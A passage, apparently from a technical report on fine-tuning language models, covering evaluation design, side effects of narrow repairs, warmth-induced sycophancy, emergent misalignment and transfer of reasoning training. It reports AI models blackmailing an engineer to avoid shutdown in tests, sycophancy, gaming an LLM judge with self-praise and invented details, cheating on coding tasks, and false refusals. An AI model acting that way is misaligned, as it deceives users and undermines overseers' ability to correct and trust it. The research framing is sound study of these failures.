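The table gives little support for a strict cap at 65 per cent. Versions 11, 12 and 14 all exceeded it on user conversations, and two of them were among the most successful releases. Version 12 stands out more clearly in the gap between the reward models, which was 27 points for that version and no more than 11 for any other. One clear failure is not enough to determine exactly where the limit should be. A company could reasonably treat either a result above 65 per cent or a large gap as a reason to read more responses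 and start with a smaller live test, without automatically rejecting the model.

### Testing how far a repair reaches

An A/B test compares two whole models, so it can't show whether a particular repair worked or what else the model learned from it. To find out, the company needs prompts held out of training and a comparison model that went through the same update without the repair. Such a test could be run on Meta's repair for Hindi speakers who got replies in English. The table describes four sets of prompts and the results to expect if the model has learned a general lesson or only memorised a narrow fix.

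| Set | Prompts | General lesson | Memorised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same failure | New Hindi messages, in Hindi and Latin script, on topics missing from the repair data | Replies in Hindi throughout | Replies in Hindi only when a message resembles a training example |
| Near transfer | Messages in Tamil, Spanish and Swahili, none of which appear in the repair data | Fewer replies in the wrong language | No improvement, or some replies in Hindi |
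| Far transfer | Unrelated instructions, such as a word limit or a request for a yes or no | The model follows more of them | No improvement |
| Regressions | English conversations, coding problems, and harmless requests that the model might refuse | No losses | Possible losses, such as Hindi replies to English speakers |

The same-failure set should include messages for which the old behaviour was right. A user who writes in Hindi to ask for an English cover letter should still get the letter in English. A model that has learned to answer every Hindi message in Hindi would fail this test.

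A repair that works only on new Hindi messages is still a success, and for many companies it's all they need. If Tamil and Spanish replies improve as well, the model may have learned a rule such as "reply in the user's language". If the model also keeps to word limits more often, it may have picked up a broader habit of checking its response against the request. But Meta also corrected its reward model's bias towards English, and that alone might improve replies in every language, even if the chat model learned nothing general from the Hindi examples. To tell these explanations apart, Meta would have to train one model with only the new examples and another with only the corrected reward.

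The company should set the held-out prompts aside before anyone writes training examples. If it splits a finished dataset at random, near-copies of the same complaint can end up in both the training and test sets. Holding out whole topics, groups of users or periods of time is safer. OpenAI used a similar precaution to test Astra against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Half the test prompts came from an attacking model that hadn't produced any of the training data. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI revised it to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. This matters because developers may have adjusted the training in response to tests that already existed.

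Held-out prompts become a less reliable test each time the company uses them to choose between candidates, since the winner may just happen to suit those prompts. To address this, the company can use one set of prompts for everyday decisions and save another for the final check.

The transfer sets have to be large too, because the effects on them are likely to be smaller than the repair itself. Suppose the comparison model answers 20 per cent of Tamil messages in the wrong language and the repaired model 17 per cent. With 500 messages for each model, *z* is only about 1.2, and the company might wrongly conclude that nothing had carried over. With 5,000 messages each, *z* is about 3.9. These tests need no users, so the company can easily add prompts. A program can also identify the language of each reply, which avoids the biases of LLM judges.

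Regression sets should cover abilities that the product's users rarely use. Between versions 8 and 14 of Meta's characters, the share of basic programming problems the model solved fell from 70.0 to 55.8 per cent, while its scores for maths and following instructions rose. An engagement test would probably not reveal the loss, because few people ask an AI character to write code.

Nie and colleagues reported that wrong-language replies fell from 75 to 1.5 per cent after the Hindi repair, but this result covers only the same-failure set. They tracked Spanish separately, and the share of replies in the user's language rose from 58 per cent in version 13 to 98 per cent in version 15. The Spanish gain could be near transfer, but the team may also have added Spanish examples, and they reported no comparison model without the Hindi repair. For Hindi, the share reached only 86 per cent in version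 15, which is hard to reconcile with a failure rate of 1.5 per cent on difficult cases unless the two measurements used different prompts or counted mismatches differently.

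## What a narrow repair changes elsewhere in the model

A model that has learned to answer Hindi messages in Hindi may also have become worse at programming, or more likely to agree with a mistaken user. The same weights contribute to nearly every response, so training that adjusts them for one purpose also changes responses the company did not mean to change.

Whether a small update helps or harms another task depends on what the two tasks need from the weights. Let *L*<sub>A</sub> be the model's error on the repair examples and *L*<sub>B</sub> its error on another task. If training takes one step of size η to reduce the first error, the second changes by about

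$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\; \nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B$$

Each ∇*L* is a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the error would change if each weight increased slightly. The dot multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. If the total is positive, both tasks need similar changes and the other task improves as well, but if it is negative, the other task gets worse. For example, in a model with two weights and gradients of (2, 1) and (−1, 1), the total is −2 + 1 = −1, so the repair makes the other task worse. In a real model, with billions of weights, the subject of the examples poorly predicts the sign, so the company has to test how the repair affects other tasks.

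Side effects also differ in kind. The model may lose an ability, so that it can no longer solve problems it used to solve, however the user asks. Its manner may change while the content stays the same, with a different tone, length or format, which an instruction can often reverse. Its general conduct may also change if, for example, it becomes less honest across many subjects. Test scores can confuse these effects, because a model that has only become chattier may fail a maths test that accepts only a bare number.

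### What Meta's characters lost and gained

Nie and colleagues compared version 7 of Meta's AI characters, the last before the public launch, with Llama 3.1 70B, the general-purpose model it came from.

| Test | What it covers | Llama | Version 7 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | School science | 94.8 | 93.1 | −1.7 |
| IFEval | Explicit instructions | 87.5 | 84.8 | −2.7 |
| GSM8K | School maths | 95.1 | 92.3 | −2.8 |
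| HumanEval | Short programs | 80.5 | 77.4 | −3.1 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 83.6 | 79.5 | −4.1 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 46.7 | 39.3 | −7.4 |
| MATH | Competition maths | 68.0 | 50.5 | −17.5 |
| MBPP | Basic programs | 86.0 | 66.6 | −19.4 |

Most of the losses are small, but the model failed more than twice as many MBPP problems as Llama. Oddly, its score on HumanEval, which also asks for short programs, barely changed. A real loss of programming ability should lower both scores. The MBPP prompts begin with worked examples and the HumanEval prompts don't, so part of the MBPP drop may reflect how the model responds to that format.

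Some of the gap may also reflect abilities the model never acquired. The paper describes the starting point only as the Llama 3.1 70B checkpoint. If that was the base model, version 7 did not receive some of the maths and programming training that Meta gave its own finished Llama.

The gap did not widen with every round of training. Most scores, with the main exception of MBPP, held steady or rose between versions 2 and 7, and IFEval climbed from about 75 to 84.8.

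As described earlier, violations of the characters' own instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 per cent between versions 2 and 8. Nie and colleagues trained for this gain. Their annotators labelled violations and rewrote the offending responses, and some held separate conversations just to test whether characters stayed in role. So although they say the gain "emerged naturally" from annotation that was mostly about how engaging the responses were, it is not evidence that training a model to be engaging also makes it follow instructions. The gain also can't be compared directly with the benchmark losses, because it is measured from version 2 rather than from Llama.

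The improvement had one setback, in version 5, when violations rose from 17.9 to 22.2 per cent. Version 5 was also one of the two versions with the most false refusals, and refusing to discuss a suitable topic counts as a violation. Overcautious safety training may therefore have caused both problems.

### Warmer answers and more mistakes

Meta's heart-trained assistant became more cheerful and less helpful, but its reward could have caused the two changes separately. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effect of tone more directly. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 responses in 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared, so that the responses sounded warmer but kept the same facts. They then fine-tuned five models, from an 8B Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses and tested the models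 with questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of the answers wrong, depending on the subject. The warm versions made 7.4 percentage points more errors on average, and the largest increase was 8.6 points, in medicine. The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages for plain questions. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief.

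Ordinary tests would not have detected this. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and scored about the same on MMLU and GSM8K, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The larger models therefore seem to have kept their abilities but become less likely to give an unwelcome answer.

To test whether any fine-tuning on these conversations would do the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the responses rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 points below. A system prompt telling the models to be warm also caused errors, but fewer than fine-tuning for warmth did, and less consistently.

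Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, disagree with the conclusion. They used 15,870 conversations from the same source and added a control that kept ChatGPT's original responses, which did at least as much damage as the warm version. For example, the 8B Llama's score on GSM8K fell from 39 to 25 per cent with the original responses but rose to 41 per cent with warm ones. They blame the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual tests. When they trained on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, most of the losses shrank or disappeared.

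Their control shows that tone is not the only cause, but they go too far in claiming that it is not the root cause. They fine-tuned only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Ibrahim and colleagues had already found that their smallest model was the one that lost general ability. ChatGPT's original responses were also a few years old, and imitating an older model's answers can itself do harm, as it did to the 4B model in the self-distillation experiments. The examples that resembled the tests came from the training portions of similar datasets, so good results were to be expected.

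Their own results also contain evidence against warmth. One test, MASK, checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true. After training on the examples that resembled the tests, the honesty scores were:

| Model | Before training | Warm tone throughout | Tone suited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
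| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

In all three models, uniform warmth lowered honesty and a suitable tone did better. The test has only 125 questions, so the smallest differences could be due to chance, but their direction matches the original study. Both mechanisms are probably real. A company that changes its model's tone should train a second version on the same data without the change.

Training examples can also combine warmth with disagreement. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that generic warmth training weakened some models' refusals of harmful requests. Training on examples in which a warm assistant calmly set limits for a difficult user avoided this problem.

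### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This spread from one narrow bad behaviour to bad behaviour in general is called emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. For each subject, the researchers generated 6,000 questions and three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They tested the trained models on 44 unrelated prompts and used GPT-4o to grade whether each answer showed an intent to harm or control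 people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

Fine-tuning on any of the sets of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers to the same questions did not, so neither the subject nor fine-tuning itself can explain the effect. The effect was much the same without the model's earlier safety training, and reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused broad misalignment. The rate of misalignment varies widely with the model and the data. Wang and colleagues cite another team's 14-billion-parameter models, which gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time and coherent answers 99 per cent of the time.

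The best-supported explanation is that the training strengthens a character the model learned to imitate in pretraining, where its data included the words of many people and fictional characters, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice can make each wrong answer more likely separately, or it can strengthen a character who would give all of them. Strengthening the character improves the fit to every example at once, but it also makes the character's other behaviour more likely.

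Wang and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They compared 2.1 million features before and after the harmful fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o and looked for misaligned answers. The most influential feature responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the misalignment.

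In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text that activates such features and found stories about villains and domination.

Other researchers attribute the effect to the intent that the examples imply, or to properties of the training process. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the competing explanations come from different set-ups, so nobody can test them against each other. It also cites evidence that the measured rate changes a lot when a different judge grades the same answers, and that the usual score doesn't separate malice from a general loss of ability. The effect also spreads unevenly across questions. *What Shapes Emergent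 Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would later draw bad answers.

Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment after training on ordinary human-written data only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned. Training data from user feedback is not deliberately wrong, but a company can collect wrong answers by accident. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures of good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health answers or 75 per cent of the code was bad. Subtle errors did slightly more harm than absurd ones, and they are also the kind that users and annotators approve by mistake.

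The villain feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, before any misaligned answers appeared in the tests. This increase could serve as an early warning, although the researchers already knew which feature to watch. Reward hacking can also lead to other bad behaviour. Models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks showed no misalignment on the 44 prompts but became more deceptive in other tests, which is a reason to fix even a hack that seems harmless.

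### Examples with and without reasons

Training on good answers might strengthen a good character in a model, if training on bad answers can strengthen a bad one. Anthropic had reason to try this because its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional test scenarios, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios.

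| Training data | Amount | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Claude resists temptations much like those in the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same situations, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

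To get the reasoning, the team gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote the responses, such as to work openly and within established rules. The team then removed the instructions before training, so the model learned to respond that way without them. The ranking was similar when the team cut the datasets to 8,000 conversations each, so the amount of data doesn't explain the ranking.

The last row is the most useful for planning a repair. In that data, Claude only advises a user who has a dilemma, whereas in the tests Claude itself has to act. Yet the data worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size that closely resembled the tests. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour.

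Training a model on situations close to a test can hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on such situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. The repair reduced the tested failure but little else, and the improved score made the remaining problem harder to see.

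Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone, and that combining the two works best. The table supports a slightly narrower claim, because all the added data consists of demonstrations, which differ in whether the responses give good reasons and in how well they are written. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. Without that step, misconduct was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, the advice itself or both.

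Training on documents instead of conversations provides more direct evidence for teaching principles. The team generated texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, none of them written to match the tests. Training on both lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and the benefit survived later reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program that also found that models that first read explanations of their intended values followed those values better in situations they had not trained on.

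These are a company's tests of its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that the method prevents reward hacking. Still, adding reasons to a repair takes little extra work. If a model falsely tells users that it has booked their ticket, the new examples could have it report the error and explain that the user might otherwise turn up without a seat. Developers could easily use held-out prompts to test whether this would make the model more honest about other failed tasks.

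### Mixing in old data

The usual protection against side effects is to mix older examples into each update. In the two-weight example, suppose the company adds data for the other task with weight λ. The combined step no longer harms that task once

$$\lambda \ge \frac{-\,\nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B}{\lVert \nabla L_B \rVert^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

At that weight, the repair still makes 90 per cent of the progress it would make alone. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why mixing in old data can slow a repair only slightly when the tasks conflict mildly. However, the old data protects only tasks that need similar changes to the weights.

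Nie and colleagues mixed Llama 3.1's own training data into both supervised fine-tuning and DPO to protect general abilities, and carefully adjusted the proportions. They don't report results for a model trained without this data, so nobody knows how much worse the losses in maths and programming would have been. Old and new data also have to follow the same standard. The team credits consistent annotation guidelines for its reward models' steady accuracy on old comparisons. If the guidelines had changed, the old examples would have taught the model the old standard.

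The mix should cover the same kinds of cases as the regression tests, with different prompts. Pairing old prompts with good answers from the current model is probably safer than reusing the old answers, given the damage from ChatGPT's original responses. Self-distillation, which uses the model's own probabilities as training targets, left general knowledge almost unchanged in its original experiments.

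A small amount of good data can also repair harm. Wang and colleagues took the model they had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which cut misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. Fine-tuning on a similar number of correct health answers instead cut misaligned answers to 0.5 per cent, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code. Unrelated good data can therefore stop bad behaviour from spreading without removing the original fault.

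### How large each step should be

A smaller update does less damage to other tasks. If the model already does another task as well as it can, the harm to that task grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights move, so moving them half as far causes about a quarter of the harm and achieves about half of the repair. Two half-size updates in the same direction leave the model in the same place as one full update, so small updates help mainly because the company can run its regression tests between them and change direction.

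The company can also stop training once the repair stops improving. In the warmth study, the models' warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so further passes would have risked more side effects for little gain. Meta's over-optimised version 12 shows a similar risk in reinforcement learning.

Changing the learning schedule did not make up for bad data when Zhang and colleagues tested it on one harmful dataset. They found no run in which the model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

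Small changes can also accumulate over many updates. Nie and colleagues measured drift in reinforcement learning against a moving average of earlier checkpoints instead of a frozen model. Penalising this drift limits how fast the model changes but not how far it can eventually move, because the average follows it. A company that releases many small updates should therefore compare each candidate with a fixed early version as well as with the previous one. Twenty updates that each lower the programming score by half a point would all pass a comparison with the previous version, but together they would leave the model ten points worse.

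## Experiments on whether reasoning practice carries over to other tasks

Companies mix old data into an update so that fixing one problem doesn't make the model worse at other tasks. With reasoning practice, they hope for far transfer, where training on one kind of task improves performance on a very different kind. For example, a model might get better at programming after practising on thousands of mathematics problems.

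Experiments on this mostly follow one design. Researchers take a starting model, train it by reinforcement learning on one kind of task, test it on other kinds, and compare its scores with the starting model's. The transfer from task A to task B is

$$T_{A\to B} = s_B(\text{model trained on A}) - s_B(\text{starting model})$$

where *s* with the subscript B is the score on task B. If a model solves 40 per cent of a set of logic puzzles, and 45 per cent after practising only algebra, the transfer is 5 points. But a gain like this can have causes that have little to do with reasoning.

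### Gains that only look like transfer

Answer format is one such cause. Many experiments start from a base model, which hasn't learned to answer in the form that grading software expects. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, found that the base version of Qwen3-8B often wrote the code for a line break as ordinary text, so its programs wouldn't run. When the grading software corrected this, the model's score on the MBPP programming test rose from 9.8 to 43.1 without any training. Practice on almost any task could teach a model to avoid such mistakes and so raise its programming score.

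Response length can also make results misleading. LLM judges tend to favour long answers, and some problems need more working than a model usually writes. A base model may also keep writing until it is cut off. In the same study, 25.6 per cent of the smaller Qwen3-4B base model's answers on Arena-Hard reached the 4,096-token limit, compared with 1.4 per cent after training on chat prompts. Some of that model's improvement in conversation probably came from finishing more of its answers.

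Old test questions may have leaked into the pretraining data, so practice might only make the model better at recalling the answers. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using programs to generate new puzzles. Testing on exams held after the model's release also helps.

The result can also depend on the starting model. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that Alibaba's Qwen models get better at mathematics even when the rewards are random or deliberately wrong, and that other model families respond much less. Most of the experiments below start from Qwen models, so a gain in mathematics is weak evidence of transfer unless the researchers also test another model family or include a run with random rewards.

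### From one puzzle to another

Reasoning Gym is a library of more than 100 programs, each of which generates puzzles of one type and checks the answers. To test near transfer, Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model that could already follow instructions, on several types of puzzle from one category, then tested it on another type from the same category. Accuracy rose by 11.7 points in algebra, 7.4 in algorithms and 6.3 in arithmetic, but only 2 in pattern recognition and 3.3 in games. Each test had 50 problems, which the researchers ran three times, so the two smallest gains amount to one or two problems per run.

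They then trained a separate model on each of four categories and tested it on other categories. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and a dash means the paper reports no result for that combination.

| Test | Before training | After algebra | After algorithms | After logic | After games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | 52.9 | – | 45.6 |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | 46.1 | 45.2 | – | – |
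| Geometry | 0.8 | – | 23.2 | – | 6.8 |
| Algorithms | 13.5 | 20.7 | – | 16.4 | – |
| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | 28.9 | 22.5 |
| Pattern recognition | 11.6 | – | – | 24.9 | 24.7 |
| Games | 8.4 | 9.2 | – | 7.6 | – |
| ARC (abstract grid puzzles) | 6.5 | 4.2 | – | – | 4.3 |

Accuracy rose in 13 of the 16 combinations, and Stojanovski and colleagues conclude that practice builds reasoning skills that carry over between categories. The games results give reason to doubt this. The model soon stopped improving at games during training, yet its algebra score rose by almost 22 points. The researchers attribute the gain to practice at satisfying constraints, but the model might instead have learned to put its answer where the grading software looks for it. Correct formatting earned part of the training reward, and the models learned it almost at once. The accuracy figures exclude those formatting points,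 but better formatting could still raise accuracy by letting the software find more of the correct answers.

Practice on the puzzles also helped one of two models on a standard test. After training on algebra, arithmetic and geometry puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score on MATH, a large set of competition problems, rose from 48.5 to 58.2. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained for longer, but its score rose only from 45.1 to 46.2, which is within the margin of error. Using new puzzles keeps leaked answers out of this training, but MATH is an old public test, and Qwen's earlier training data may have included it.

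Practising one mathematical skill can improve others. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a 4B Qwen3 model practised finding counterexamples and improved on four standard mathematics tests, so the transfer was within mathematics. The gains appeared after reinforcement learning, not after an earlier stage of imitating examples.

### From one subject to another

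Cheng and colleagues built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, tables, and simulation, where the model predicts what a program will do without running it. To study transfer, they trained a separate copy of a Qwen2.5 base model on 3,000 problems from each domain. They did this with both the 7B and 32B models and evaluated the trained copies on 13 tests.

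Scores in mathematics, code and science improved after practice in other domains, while scores in logic, simulation and tables mostly improved only after practice in the same domain. Practice in other domains also helped more with easier problems. It helped much more with MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, than with AIME, a harder competition, and more with short programs than with the harder problems in LiveCodeBench.

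To guard against format effects, the team continued each run until its scores levelled off, by which time the model should have learned the format. The 32B model, which followed instructions better from the start, showed much the same pattern. Cheng and colleagues suspect that mathematics, code and science benefit because they are common in pretraining data. It is therefore unclear whether the practice adds ability or brings out ability the model already had.

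*When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Training on logic raised accuracy on a logic test to about 97 per cent, while models trained on mathematics or science levelled off at around 30 per cent. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also found that gains or losses in other domains depended markedly on which domain a model practised. Similarly, in Reasoning Gym, performance on ARC, which Guru classes as logic, got slightly worse after practice on algebra or games, and performance on games hardly changed after practice on algebra or logic.

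Training on harder mathematics problems can make a model worse at other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained the 7B model for 200 steps on either a full range of mathematics problems or mainly difficult ones. The model trained on mainly difficult problems scored higher on AIME (21.7 versus 15.8) but lower on HumanEval, which tests short programs (73.1 versus 82.3). Its HumanEval score fell sharply after about 100 steps, which a team testing only mathematics would have missed.

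Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, added tests in law, finance and medicine. They compared 18 published models with their starting models on 16 tests. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains a model had practised and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere, but results varied widely between models. Eight of the 18 got worse in the domains they had practised, and without the two largest gains, both by coding models, the average change in practised domains would be about −0.2 points. In other domains, six models improved, and the changes ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24.

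Hu and colleagues also trained three models, which gives better evidence because they could use the same settings each time. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason by imitating a larger one, and trained it on 40,000 problems in mathematics, code, or other subjects that rely on knowledge. Practice on mathematics helped with code, but practice on either one lowered accuracy in the knowledge subjects. Practice on the knowledge subjects helped with mathematics but made the model worse at those subjects. They suggest that skills transfer well between mathematics and code because both involve fixed logical steps, which legal and medical questions often lack.

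Answer format may also have affected these results. One of the published models, trained on finance, scored 1.28 per cent on the medical test PubMedQA, down from 3.26 per cent for its starting model. PubMedQA's answers are yes, no or maybe, so random guessing would score about 33 per cent. Scores this low suggest that the scoring software failed to recognise most of the answers, in which case they are a poor measure of medical reasoning.

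The result also depended on the starting model. After practice on mathematics, the DeepSeek model's accuracy on everything else fell by 1.81 points, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's rose by 1.41. Hu and colleagues treat the two results as consistent because both models improved about 5 points more on mathematics than on other tasks. But whether other tasks get better or worse matters more to a company than the size of that gap.

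### Between visual tasks

Transfer was also uneven between tasks that involve images. In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) sorted visual tasks into six categories, including reading charts, solving science problems, finding and counting objects, and writing captions. They trained two Qwen models on 100,000 examples from one category at a time. Training on nearly any other category made the older model worse at finding and counting objects, typically by 3 or 4 points. Training on captions and instructions lowered that model's scores in every other category by 2 to 8 points. Some transfer was positive. Training on spatial tasks raised science scores by 3.5 points in one model and 6.6 in the other.

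The largest losses were in captioning and instruction following, where the older model's score fell by 16 to 36 points after practice on any other category. Much of this loss came from the way the model answered. After practice on all five other categories, its score fell from 64.8 to 26.8 because it gave terse answers to every request. With clearer instructions and a different answer format, the score was 47.7. It exceeded the original score, reaching 70.6, only when the team added open-ended tasks scored by an LLM judge.

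The judge led to a new form of reward hacking. The model began to praise its own answers, with lines like "This satisfies all requirements", and to invent details such as exact pixel measurements. The team stopped this by telling the judge to give the lowest score to any response in which the model evaluated its own answer.

Training on a mixture of all six categories, with the same total of 100,000 examples, improved both models in every category. This removed the negative transfer, but it doesn't show that skills carried over, because the models had practised every category in the tests.

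Sarch and colleagues also examined the models' written reasoning. Backtracking appeared in 48 per cent of responses after practice on science problems, compared with an average of 27 per cent across the categories. Average reasoning length ranged from 76 words on general-knowledge questions to 1,983 on spatial tasks. These differences may explain why practice on one category often failed to help with another, but the team didn't test this by adding or removing the behaviours.

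### Training on chat and testing on mathematics

A program can check the answers to most of these practice problems, but few requests to a chat model have one correct answer. Yin and colleagues tested whether practice on open-ended requests improves mathematics, and whether practice on mathematics improves conversation. They varied the prompts and the reward separately, whereas earlier comparisons had usually changed both together and so couldn't show which mattered.

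Each version started from Qwen3-4B-Base and was trained with the same algorithm for 15 passes over 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions in many subjects, or open-ended chat requests. For mathematics and web questions, the reward came either from checking the final answer or from a reward model. The reward model saw only the prompt and the response, without a reference answer, so only it could score the chat requests.

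| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, checked answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
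| Imitating mathematics solutions | 65.8 | 62.2 | 5.2 | 25.5 |
| Imitating chat responses | 46.2 | 64.6 | 2.6 | 12.6 |

On MATH500, training on chat was about as good as training on mathematics. The scores, 79.2 and 79.8, differ by three problems out of 500. When the team repeated another run with a new random seed, its score changed by 2 points, so a 0.6-point difference is too small to be meaningful.

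Both the prompts and the reward affected conversational performance. Training on mathematics with checked answers produced 45 per cent of chat training's gain on AlpacaEval and 71 per cent on Arena-Hard. Using the reward model on mathematics prompts added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, perhaps because correct solutions to a competition problem differ little in other ways. It added 12.7 points on web questions. With the reward model, scores rose as the prompts became more open-ended.

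Chat training still led on Arena-Hard, by 77.0 to 62.8, after a correction for length and formatting, so longer answers don't explain all of its advantage. The size of the advantage depends on the judge. On AlpacaEval, chat training led mathematics training by 31 points with Qwen2-72B, the main judge, and by 13 points with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Did the model reason better?

Yin and colleagues sorted the wrong answers on MATH500 into format errors and reasoning errors. A language model first classified the answers, fixed rules corrected some of its labels, and the researchers checked all the remaining format errors by hand.

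| Training | Correct | Format errors | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 1.8% | 26.6% |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8% | 0.6% | 19.6% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 0.8% | 20.0% |

Only 1 point of the 7.6-point gain from chat training came from fewer format errors. But the researchers counted endless repetition, restated problems and unfinished answers as reasoning errors. Base models often make these mistakes, so some of the drop in reasoning errors may come from the model learning to finish its answers, though the results don't show how much.

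The gains in programming look more like the result of learning the response format. After one pass through the prompts, the HumanEval score fell from 58.5 to 7.3 with mathematics training and to 20.1 with chat training. After five passes, both scores were above 81. Yin and colleagues attribute the early scores mainly to how quickly each model learned the response format. They didn't repeat the error analysis for code, so it is unclear how much of the final gain reflects better programming.

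Leaked questions are unlikely to explain all of the improvement in mathematics. Chat training raised the average AIME score from 7.7 to 11.7. The model improved on all three exams, including the 2026 exam, which took place after Qwen3's release. However, each exam has only 30 problems.

How far the skills had to transfer is also debatable. Mathematics and statistics made up only 4.4 per cent of the chat prompts, or about 220 requests, but technology and computing made up 24 per cent. Better programming after chat training may therefore reflect transfer between fairly similar tasks. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may also have recognised correct answers and good reasoning without a reference answer.

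None of the runs used random rewards, so the experiment doesn't rule out that Qwen would have improved at mathematics with almost any reward. Training on just 1,000 chat prompts produced most of the gain, raising its MATH500 score to 76.4. The results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct add to the doubt. Its MATH500 score rose from 43.6 to 46.8 after mathematics training and to 47.2 after chat training, and its HumanEval score rose by less than 2 points in both cases. Llama had already been trained to follow instructions, so these smaller gains could reflect either its model family or its earlier training. Chat training still improved its conversation much more than mathematics training did, raising its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 45.9, compared with 27.2 after mathematics training.

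Supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 examples did much worse than reinforcement learning on most tests. Imitating mathematics solutions lowered the MATH500 score from 71.6 to 65.8, and imitating chat responses lowered it to 46.2. But the comparison is uneven, because the examples came from different datasets and the model went through them only three times. Imitating mathematics solutions did raise the AIME score from 7.7 to 14.8, slightly above the 14.3 from reinforcement learning on mathematics. On GPQA, a four-option science test, the same model scored 10.1 per cent, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, which again suggests a problem with format.

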